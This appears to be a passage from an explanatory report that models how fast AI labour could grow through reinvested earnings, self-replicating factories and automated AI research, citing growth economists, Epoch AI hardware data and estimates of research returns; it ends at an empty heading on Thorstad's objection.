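World population growth peaked three years after von Foerster's paper and has slowed since. The curve nevertheless kept its reputation for decades because population initially grew faster than it predicted. The curve's growth rate in any year is one divided by the number of years left, which gives about 1.6 per cent for 1963, less than the actual rate. The predicted rate rose to 2 per cent by 1977 and 3 per cent by 1993, while actual growth slowed to 1.8 per cent in the 1980s. IBTimes UK reports that the population fell below the curve in about 1993, though Willms describes it as still above the curve in 1994.

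The boom came more from falling mortality, especially among children, than from extra births, according to Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026). In the growth formula, m is the number of daughters born multiplied by the share who survive. Medicine and better nutrition can raise that share quickly, but never above 100 per cent. Once it reaches that limit, m can rise only if women have more children, and they were having fewer. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960, and lists contraception, women's education and employment, and urbanisation among the causes.

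Kremer's fuller model explains why this happened only after a long period of acceleration. Families can expand a population only so fast, however much food there is. While technology improved slowly, births kept pace and absorbed nearly all the gains. But the loop also kept speeding up technological progress, until output grew faster than population could and income per person rose. Kremer argues that once people are rich enough, further increases in income lead them to have fewer children. Higher wages make a parent's time more valuable, and parents invest more in educating each child. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) describes the same history as thousands of years of almost unchanged living standards, followed by a dramatic rise in less than two centuries.

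The shift to small families, which demographers call the demographic transition, stopped population growth from accelerating. Population could not have become infinite even without it, because human biology limits growth to 5 per cent a year. Growth on von Foerster's curve passes that limit in about 2007. If families had kept having as many children as they could, population would have grown exponentially from then on. Ord's minimum generation time rules out singular growth in AI for the same reason. The United Nations estimates that 8.2 billion people were alive in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

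### Labour as an outside input

Since the transition, more output has meant richer people instead of more people. Economists who model growth therefore usually set the population's growth rate outside the model, as a fixed number n. Korinek (2018) describes this convention in the lecture slides *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, where machines absorb investment while the number of humans follows its own law, such as growth at a constant rate n. Karnofsky similarly observes that growth models normally include the steps from people to ideas and from ideas to output, but often leave out the step from output back to people because it doesn't describe the modern world.

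A society can save more and build more machines, but if every machine needs an operator, each extra machine adds less than the last. Population growth can also limit the growth of technology. In a version of the research equation that Kremer discusses, where improvements get harder to find, a constant population keeps improving technology, but by a smaller percentage each year. Steady progress then requires a steadily growing population, so birth rates set the economy's long-run pace of growth.

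If firms can manufacture labour, n depends on how much of its output an economy spends on new workers, rather than being fixed. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) similarly suggests that AI might restore von Foerster's broken loop by turning money into researchers.

Karnofsky's essay gives a numerical example of the revived loop, in which 100 people each produce one unit of resources a year. Making one duplicate takes ten units of output, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5 per cent. The table shows total output under his assumptions, taking ideas to be proportional to the number of people, and compares it with two cases in which half of the loop is missing.

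| Total output in year | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas, but no duplicates | 100 | 122 | 155 | 198 |
| Duplicates, but no new ideas | 100 | 146 | 236 | 380 |
| Both | 100 | 189 | 607 | 6,429 |

With duplicates alone, the population grows by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, which is the simplest form of this report's exponential model. Output also grows exponentially, by 5 per cent a year, if ideas are the only source of growth. When the two are combined, growth accelerates. By year 15 the population is growing by 59 per cent a year, because each person produces almost six times as much as at the start and output is used to create new people. An economy that can copy its workers therefore grows exponentially through copying alone, but needs a continuing supply of improvements to grow faster.

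The example leaves out everything that might slow growth. Making a duplicate always takes ten units, and the hundredth idea is as easy to find as the first. Karnofsky allows that ideas may become harder to find and that natural resources must eventually limit the economy. He still thinks the economy could double every year or even every month before reaching those limits, whereas over the past century it doubled every few decades.

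### Humans and machines under one law

Korinek goes further than adding a new kind of worker to an old model. He describes humans and machines in the same way, as entities that absorb resources, supply labour and multiply at a rate that depends on what they absorb:

L′ = G(x)·L

Here L is the amount of labour this period, L′ is the amount next period, and x is the resources each unit uses. G is the growth function, which differs between humans and machines. For a person, x is food, housing and education, and for a machine it is electricity, repairs and new hardware. If x is just enough for upkeep, G equals 1 and the amount of labour stays constant. The fixed labour growth rate n of ordinary growth theory is the special case in which G doesn't depend on x.

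Treating humans and machines alike leads to a Malthusian result. Production in Korinek's model also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. As humans and machines multiply, each additional unit of labour produces less, until it only just covers its own upkeep. If a machine produces less than it uses, a society that wants to support as many humans as possible builds none. Once machines are productive enough to produce a surplus, the economy can support more humans with them than without them.

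Whether the surplus reaches humans depends on who owns it. If machines keep getting more productive, both the value of human labour and the number of humans fall towards zero in Korinek's model, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Humans own everything, including the machines.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that human consumption requires.
- Human labour remains essential for something that machines cannot do without.

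A later version of the slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), lists possible remedies, such as a guaranteed subsistence income and reserving some property for humans. Both versions are theoretical and contain no estimate of how quickly machines could multiply.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so the size of the AI population is a measure of hardware. An instance earns revenue and attracts attention, which can finance more instances. One AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment. The paper estimates that a cycle takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

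A small gain per cycle can become a large one over many cycles. If each AI instance leaves 1.1 instances in the next cycle, the AI population grows elevenfold in 25 cycles and about 93,000-fold in 120. A human population reproducing at its biological limit would grow fourfold in the same time.

Lo and Zhao also allow for failures, which can undo much of the advantage. Instances that share a model or a data centre can all fail at once, and losses compound just as gains do. Suppose each cycle has a one-in-fifty chance of a failure that only a tenth of the instances survive. Over 25 cycles, the population has about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding failure and growing elevenfold. A single failure leaves it roughly where it started, while humans growing at their maximum rate would have increased fourfold. In the long run, average growth falls from 10 per cent a cycle to about 5. If no instances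 survive a failure, the population cannot recover.

The paper is mainly about who restores AI instances after a failure. An instance that spends some of its resources on helping humans has less left to multiply with, so in ordinary times competition works against it. Helpful behaviour can still spread if people restore helpful systems first and AI systems can't easily restore themselves. The human growth rate also depends on how AI systems behave, so neither population's growth rate is set outside the model. Lo and Zhao don't estimate how many new instances one instance finances.

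### Hiring workers and waiting for factories

A new industry can expand its workforce by 50 per cent a year by hiring people from other industries, but this doesn't increase the total number of workers. An industry that began with 1 per cent of all workers and grew at that rate would employ everyone in less than twelve years, and its growth would then depend on births. Immigration likewise increases a country's workforce without increasing the world's population.

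AI labour can also appear to grow in this way. A company that moves half its chips from serving customers to research has more AI researchers the next day, but the same stock of AI labour, A. The number of AI systems working in one laboratory could therefore rise much faster than the stock that the exponential model describes.

Growth in AI labour is also subject to delays. Copying a model takes little time, but each copy needs hardware to run on, and chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. If compute grew by only 5 per cent a year and software efficiency did not improve, AI labour would grow no faster than the human population can at its biological limit. But the two kinds of labour respond differently to spending. Higher spending can pay for more chip factories to be built at the same time, and their chips can run a fully trained model on the day they are installed.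 Spending that greatly increased the number of births would add no trained engineers for about twenty years.

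## AI labour that pays for and builds its own hardware

AI systems can help produce more AI labour without improving any software. They do paid work, their operator spends part of the earnings on chips, data centres and electricity, and the new hardware runs more AI systems. If software efficiency (S) stays constant, AI labour (A) grows at the same rate as compute (C).

### From chips to workers

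Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so the amount of hardware determines how many copies can run. If one worker-equivalent needs u units of compute, then

A = C/u

This is A = C × S again, with S = 1/u.

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used model (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). On paper, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*). The number of operations needed to run an AI worker is far less certain. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, the chips could run about 40 million AI workers. Because the chips run around the clock, these workers would do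 as much in a year as 170 million people who each work 2,000 hours, slightly more than the US labour force.

That figure assumes that every chip is installed and running at its rated speed, and that software turns computation into work as efficiently as a brain does, so it is not an estimate of the AI labour that existed at the end of 2025. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) notes that the plausible range around Carlsmith's estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If a worker needed a hundred times more computation, the same chips would do the work of 1.7 million people.

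### The digital-worker equation

Erdil and Besiroglu's equation describes how the stock of digital workers grows when an economy invests in them. With A for the stock and c for the cost of a worker, it reads

dA/dt = sfY/c − δA

- Y is the economy's output per year, in dollars.
- s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests.
- f is the share of that investment that goes into AI rather than other equipment.
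- c is the cost, in compute and electricity, of an AI system that does one person's work.
- δ is the share of AI labour that wears out each year.

The economy spends sfY dollars a year on AI, and every c dollars buys one more worker. If each worker-equivalent produces y dollars a year and nothing else produces anything, then Y = yA, and A factors out:

dA/dt = (sfy/c − δ)A

This is dA/dt = rA, with

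r = (reinvested share × output per worker / cost per worker) − wear

In an example with invented figures, an AI worker earns $50,000 a year after running costs, and its operator spends half of that on hardware. The hardware for one more worker costs $20,000, and 20 per cent of the stock wears out each year. Each worker pays for 1.25 new ones a year, so r = 1.25 − 0.2 = 1.05. The stock grows 2.9-fold each year, from 1,000 workers to about 2,900 after one year, 8,200 after two and 23,300 after three.

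Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of a worker at about $15,000. They divide the computation that a brain would perform in a year, 3 × 10^22 operations, by the 2 × 10^18 operations a year that a dollar of hardware provided when they wrote. Their model also includes ordinary equipment such as buildings and tools, which AI workers need as much as people do. In this model, the economy grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

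c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At $15,000 per worker, the condition holds if the economy saves at least 20 per cent of its output. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

Ignoring wear, the growth rate in the model is proportional to s/c^0.7, so halving c, the cost of an AI worker, raises the growth rate by 62 per cent instead of doubling it. The exponent is less than 1 because each AI worker also needs a building and tools, which cost as much as before.

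Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investing and having working AI reduce growth only slightly. Delays reduce growth more when it is fast. A one-year delay lowers a growth rate of 0.3 to 0.24 and a rate of 1 to 0.57, according to the delay equation given earlier. The weakest part of the calculation is the $15,000 figure, which comes from an estimate of the brain's computing power and not from the running cost of any AI system that can do an average worker's job.

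### Dearer chips and cheaper work

In the illustrative case, the growth rate depends on how quickly a worker earns back the price of its hardware. The table varies the price and the earnings, but keeps reinvestment at half of earnings and wear at 20 per cent.

| Case | New workers each worker pays for per year | r | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 earned, $20,000 hardware | 1.25 | 1.05 | 8 months |
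| Hardware costs 30% more | 0.96 | 0.76 | 11 months |
| Hardware costs twice as much | 0.63 | 0.43 | 20 months |
| Workers earn half as much | 0.63 | 0.43 | 20 months |
| Hardware costs twice as much and workers earn half as much | 0.31 | 0.11 | 6 years |
| Workers earn $8,000 | 0.20 | 0 | no growth |

A price rise of 30 per cent is realistic. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU, the main type of AI chip, had risen by about that much since the start of the year. It said the most likely cause was rapid buying by OpenAI and Anthropic.

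A one-time rise in hardware prices slows growth but leaves it exponential, while prices that keep rising eventually stop it. Suppose the cost of hardware in the example rises by 20 per cent every year. After ten years, each worker pays for only enough hardware to replace what wears out. The stock peaks at about 42 times its starting size, whereas at constant prices it would have grown 38,000-fold in that time.

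Earnings may also fall because AI workers compete with one another for customers and equipment. In Erdil and Besiroglu's production formula, doubling the number of workers while equipment stays the same raises output by 62 per cent, so output per worker falls by 19 per cent. If that happened at every doubling in the example, the stock would stop growing at about 450 times its starting size. If the economy also doubled its buildings, tools and vehicles, output would double and output per worker would stay the same. Lasting exponential growth therefore requires the economy to expand everything AI workers use.

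### Capital that needs no scarce labour

In standard growth theory, each extra machine adds less than the last because investment can't supply more people to run it. If AI can do every job, labour becomes another kind of equipment. Let K be the value of all equipment, including AI hardware and robots, and suppose that each dollar's worth produces a dollars of output a year. Then

dK/dt = saK − δK

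and the economy grows at the constant rate sa − δ. Economists call this the AK model, after its formula for output, in which A stands for productivity and not for AI labour. The digital-worker formula has the same form, with y/c in place of a. As in Karnofsky's example with duplicates alone, growth needs no new ideas and doesn't speed up, because a second factory with its own machines and AI workers makes exactly as much as the first.

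The AK model treats all equipment as a single good, but chips and excavators are not interchangeable. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy with many goods can grow when labour is never scarce and every good is made from other goods.

Suppose an economy makes only machines and chips. Producing one machine a year ties up one machine and two chips, and producing one chip a year ties up half a machine and one chip. An economy with two machines and four chips can therefore make one machine and two chips a year. Both stocks grow at 50 per cent a year (r = 0.5) and stay in the same proportion. If engineers halve the equipment needed to make chips, r rises only to 0.67, because making a machine still ties up as much equipment as before.

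Von Neumann's method finds the fastest rate at which all goods can grow together, and the mix of goods that achieves it. An economy with too much of some goods and too little of others grows more slowly at first.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, applied a standard growth model to machines that can replace people. Each input has a weight, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one per cent. Labour has a weight of 0.25, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the human population grows by 1.5 per cent. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a rate of 0.347 a year. While computers can't replace workers, output grows at

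(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.043

or 4.3 per cent a year, which doubles it every 16 years. Once machines can do any job, labour's weight passes to computers, and the rate becomes

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45

or 45 per cent a year, a doubling every 18 months. Falling computer prices now matter far more, since they have a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.02. The smaller denominator means that reinvestment also amplifies every improvement about twice as much as before. If people insist on human workers for some services, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

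In Hanson's model, each machine worker produces less and less because the number of machines grows faster than output. With his figures, the number of machines grows at a rate of about 0.8 a year, doubling roughly every ten months. A machine's earnings fall as fast as the price of computers, halving every two years. The ratio of earnings to cost, y/c, therefore stays constant, and so does the growth rate.

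Hanson departs from the AK model by assuming that doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent, which means reinvestment alone can't sustain growth. If computer prices stopped falling, growth under his formula would be only 4.3 per cent a year, even with machines doing every job. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from cheaper computers, and in his main model their price falls for reasons outside the economy.

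In a variant of the model, technology improves with production experience, and the results become extremely sensitive to the parameter values. Lowering labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. Hanson assumed that technology improves independently of production experience to keep his estimates conservative, although he also assumed that equipment never wears out and can be used immediately.

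### Robots and factories

So far, AI labour has bought its hardware from an industry that people run. If AI systems also controlled the robots that mine ore, build factories and make chips, the loop could run without human labour. Parts of the loop already run this way. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes an automated plant near Mount Fuji, owned by the Japanese manufacturer FANUC, where robots have assembled other robots around the clock since 2001. But assembly is only one part of the loop, which also has to produce the steel, motors, chips and electricity.

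In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applies von Neumann's method to the whole supply chain. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder combines the 2017 tables with data on each industry's equipment to estimate how fast the supply chain could grow if robots and AI did all the work and technology did not otherwise improve.

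*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the technical version. Let x be the list of how much each industry produces per year. Let M hold the materials and services used up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment that must be in place. If the economy consumes nothing, then

x = Mx + Dx + B(dx/dt)

Everything produced is used up, replaces existing equipment or adds to it. If the output of every industry grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx, where x is the list of outputs. Von Neumann's rate is the largest g at which production can cover all these uses with positive outputs.

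With construction delays and costlier mining included, the growth rate is 0.59 a year (doubling every 1.2 years) if plants run as hard as they could in an emergency, and 0.95 a year (doubling every nine months) if they never stop. The calculation assumes delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Tables for other industrial countries give similar results.

The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows. The calculation assumes $30,000 for a robot body that replaces about four workers by running day and night, and $425,000 for a server and its share of a data centre, which can do the thinking of about 130 workers. If replacing labour cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years, with plants running no harder than they do now. Most of the equipment the economy needs is ordinary machinery, metal and buildings, and the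 time these take to reproduce determines how fast it can grow.

These rates are upper limits because they assume an economy that consumes nothing and already has the ideal mix of industries. Binder estimates that output would double every 20 months if the economy reinvested half of it. If the economy reinvested everything but gave up fossil fuels at today's costs, output would double closer to every two years. The US economy today also produces too many services and consumer goods and too little machinery. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more to double again.

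A reader of the technical version objected that advanced chip production might hold everything else back because it is complex, takes years to expand, and might not respond much to extra spending. The reply was that chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long lead times by building more chip plants, though the tables might hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger sector. The objection is stronger for the early years, when AI would have to expand an industry that people built for much slower growth.

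Another reader asked who would buy so much output. A firm that sells AI labour to buy more chips needs customers, but robots that make more robots need only an owner who wants more of them. Their number could grow even while the price of what they make collapses. Binder therefore measures physical output and doesn't try to convert it into GDP.

*The industrial explosion* describes growth that reaches a similar speed but starts with human workers. In the first stage, AI directs people in manual jobs. Workers become twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output and twice as many people do manual work, which together raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the next stage, autonomous factories using current physical technology reproduce themselves about once a year. The essay measures this stage's speed by the robot doubling time, which is the time needed to double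 the number of robots and other machines that do physical work.

Actual robot production is growing much more slowly, doubling about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, though the rate varies widely between types of robot. Supplies of high-precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, currently limit humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times what manufacturers make now. Until new factories open, output can't rise much above its present trend.

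| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Physical output | 9 months to 1.2 years | Full automation, everything reinvested |
| Binder | Physical output | 20 months | Full automation, half reinvested |
| *The industrial explosion* | Robots and factories | About 1 year | Full automation of cognitive work, current physical technology |
| Hanson | World output | 18 months | Machines do every job, computer prices halve every 2 years |
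| Hanson | World output | 27 months | The same, but some jobs stay human |
| Epoch AI | Yearly robot production | About 3 years | Observed growth |

The first five rows all assume AI that can replace people across most or all of the economy, so they aren't independent evidence that such growth will happen. They suggest that with such AI, existing industrial methods would allow physical output to double in one to two years.

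### Chips and spending in 2026

The world's stock of AI chips is already growing as fast as the automated economies in these models. Epoch AI estimates that the stock, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025, a growth rate of 1.10 a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed the latest annual growth as 2.6 times, a rate of 0.96.

New capacity has grown more steadily than the total stock. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

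These figures count rated computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database includes chips that companies have received but not yet switched on, and it doesn't subtract retired chips, although these are probably a small share of the total because the stock is so new. Rated computing power can also be a poor guide to how many AI systems the chips can run, because that also depends on memory and the links between chips. On an index that takes these into account, capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year. The number of copies that the world's hardware can run may therefore be growing much faster than its rated computing power.

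Compute grows because companies spend more on it and because each dollar buys more. Spending by the hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud data centres, has risen by about 70 per cent a year, and chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends imply that compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, which is within the two- to threefold range that Epoch AI gives for the near future. On a logarithmic scale, roughly two-thirds of that growth comes from higher spending.

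AI capital spending is growing faster than the income that used to pay for it. In July 2026, analysts expected it to reach about $730 billion for the year, up from $485 billion in January's forecasts, according to The Next Web (2026). The operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grows by only about 23 per cent a year. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's projection that, on these trends, the five companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. FactSet (2026) describes a shift among the five companies towards borrowing, new shares and leases.

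Outside capital is therefore paying for a growing part of the hardware. Much of the companies' own cash comes from advertising, retail and business software, which would exist without AI labour. People still design the chips, run the factories that make them and build the data centres. In the equations, most of the growth in compute comes from outside rather than from the rA that AI labour would add by itself.

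Anthropic comes closer to the loop in the digital-worker equation because it sells the work of its AI systems and spends heavily on the compute that runs them. According to Epoch AI, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows fourfold annually. Revenue from customers can now cover a large part of spending on that scale. But investors also fund the company, and its revenue has grown partly because its models have improved, so these figures can't be used to estimate how fast it would grow by reinvesting its earnings if its software stayed the same.

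A single company can also expand its AI compute faster than the world's stock grows by taking a larger share of that stock. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its compute roughly quadrupled each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15 and 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the stock.

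Epoch AI calculates that total AI capital spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute from then on, even with chips becoming more cost-effective. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled annually, it would reach $64 trillion in 2033, more than half of current gross world product. Investors and existing businesses can't supply that much from today's economy, so growth at that pace could continue only if AI greatly increased the world's output.

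## When AI research raises AI's own output in proportion

If the supply of chips stops growing, compute (C) is fixed and AI labour grows only as fast as software efficiency (S). If AI systems do the software research, each improvement in S also increases the AI labour available to find the next one.

In March 2025, when humans still did most AI research, Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. Their figure lies between estimates of about eight months for training language models and about four months for running them, though the four-month estimate partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They also noted that the compute used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that once such copies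 could do all the research, software efficiency might double every month or two. Whether that pace would then hold, slow or increase depends on how much progress a larger AI workforce makes.

### Two statements of proportionality

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates Good's argument and identifies the assumption it depends on most. This "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth generation is 117 times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. When he later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on it.

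The thesis is a comparison between each system and its successor, with no reference to time, so it implies exponential growth over the years only if the time between generations stays constant.

Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, put time into the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, the speed at which a system improves equals the design effort that goes into it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. Once AI does nearly all the designing, the effort is proportional to the system's own ability. If difficulty is a constant, R, then

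dA/dt = A/R

This is the exponential model with r = 1/R. Bostrom's variable is intelligence, but the equation is easier to interpret if the variable is AI labour, because R is then the number of worker-years of research needed to add one worker-equivalent. If R is 2, r is 0.5 a year and the stock of AI labour doubles every 17 months.

Constant difficulty is a strong assumption because it requires percentage improvements to become harder to find in exact proportion to the workforce. Adding one worker-equivalent means improving the software by 0.1 per cent at a stock of 1,000, but by only 0.0001 per cent at a stock of one million. For R to stay the same, a 1 per cent improvement must therefore need a thousand times as much research at the larger stock. Exponential growth already allows for percentage improvements becoming harder at this rate.

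### The returns exponent

Bostrom's constant-difficulty case belongs to a family of equations in which the speed of growth rises with some power of the stock:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a constant and p is the returns exponent. A 1 per cent rise in AI labour raises the speed of growth by about p per cent. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(p−1). As AI labour grows, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

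To solve the equation when p is not 1, collect the A terms on one side, A^(−p)dA = k dt, and integrate:

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

If p is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks over time. It reaches zero when t = A₀^(1−p)/((p−1)k), and A becomes infinite at that moment.

The table compares three values of p. In each case the stock starts at 1 and k is 0.7, so all three begin with the same growth rate.

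| | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock after 1 year | 1.93 | 2.01 | 2.13 |
| After 3 years | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| After 5 years | 14.2 | 33.1 | 412 |
| After 7 years | 30.4 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| After 10 years | 79.6 | 1,097 | infinite since year 7.14 |
| Growth rate after 5 years | 0.41 | 0.70 | 2.33 |
| Each doubling takes | 15% longer than the last | as long as the last | 13% less time than the last |

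After one year, the largest stock is about 10 per cent bigger than the smallest, a gap that could easily be missed because of measurement error, but after seven years it is about ten million times as big.

With p = 0.8, AI labour never stops growing, but it eventually grows as the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential. At p = 0, growth is linear. Bostrom's model gives linear growth if the difficulty of adding a unit rises in proportion to A, because the added difficulty cancels the effect of the larger workforce. If difficulty falls in inverse proportion to A, p is 2.

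### Deriving the exponent for AI research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new technology. With software efficiency as the technology and L as the amount of research labour, it is

dS/dt = δL^λS^(1−β)

The constant δ measures how productive each researcher is. The other two parameters describe opposing effects on the pace of research.

- λ measures how much a larger research workforce helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, some of them duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating. At λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce speeds up research by only 41 per cent.
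- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, once software is four times as efficient, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage improvement per year.

With β above zero, steady progress needs a growing number of researchers, which is how Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies.

AI changes this, because better software produces more researchers. Ord shows the effect by replacing L with the total amount of AI labour, CS:

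dS/dt = δ(CS)^λS^(1−β) = δC^λS^(1+λ−β)

Compute is fixed, so A rises in step with S and the exponent is the same for both:

p = 1 + λ − β

If λ is 0.6, doubling AI labour speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. If β is 0.4, the same doubling makes improvements 1.32 times as hard to find, so the growth rate rises by 15 per cent with each doubling, and p is 1.2. If β is 0.8, improvements become 1.74 times as hard to find, so the growth rate falls by 13 per cent with each doubling, and p is 0.8.

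Growth is exactly exponential only if λ equals β. In that case the growth rate is

r = δC^λ

There is no obvious reason for the two parameters to be equal, since one depends on how well researchers work in parallel and the other on the supply of undiscovered ideas. In the formula, r also stays constant only while compute does. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of chips would raise r by 52 per cent.

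### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson explain the opposing effects with a simple model in which AI researchers write papers. One AI system writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two systems. In one version of the model, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four systems write in 4.5 months. Progress continues but keeps slowing, which they call a fizzle.

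In the other version, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Because the workforce doubles each time, doublings get faster if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two, and slower if it grows by more.

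To find out which side of the line real research is on, Eth and Davidson ask how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done in a field doubles. Let this ratio be ρ. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/ρ) times as much research as the last, while the workforce has doubled, so it takes 2^(1/ρ−1) times as long. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. Setting the two equal gives

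p = 2 − 1/ρ

A ratio of 1 therefore means exponential growth. Researchers can estimate the ratio before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The right-hand column gives the formula's result for each central estimate.

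| Field | Efficiency doublings per doubling of research (ρ) | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 1.75 |

Eth and Davidson regard image recognition as the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI. Efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. But the estimate of ρ has a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4, which corresponds to p between 0.75 and 1.58, so even the best evidence in the table doesn't rule out a fizzle. The estimate also measures the efficiency of training models, whereas the number of AI workers depends on the efficiency of running them. According to Eth and Davidson, a preliminary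 analysis by Epoch AI suggests that ρ is at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

The estimate in the bottom row is much rougher. A survey of many kinds of algorithm found a median improvement of 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives a ratio of about 4. But the number of programmers is a poor measure of how many people were trying to improve those algorithms.

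The formula for p ignores duplicated effort, but including it doesn't move any estimate across the line. If software and the research workforce have both grown steadily, the ratio of their growth rates equals λ/β. Substituting this into Jones's exponent gives

p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/ρ)

A lower λ, which represents more duplicated research, brings p closer to 1 but never past it. For image recognition, setting λ to 0.5 lowers p from 1.29 to 1.14. Duplication therefore makes both an acceleration and a fizzle more gradual.

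Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. Better training methods multiply the benefits of better prompting and scaffolding, which might as much as double ρ. New capabilities, which efficiency measures don't capture, might double it again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for research with fixed compute, because all the historical improvement came as computers grew more powerful. Larger computers may have made possible new easy discoveries that researchers with a fixed number of chips would never reach.

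Eth and Davidson's final range for p is 0 to 1.5, which runs from linear growth to a strong acceleration. They think an acceleration is at least fairly likely, but aren't confident either way. The ratio must eventually fall, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much useful work. They see no reason to expect that limit to be only slightly above what the first systems that can automate AI research can do.

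### Thorstad's objection

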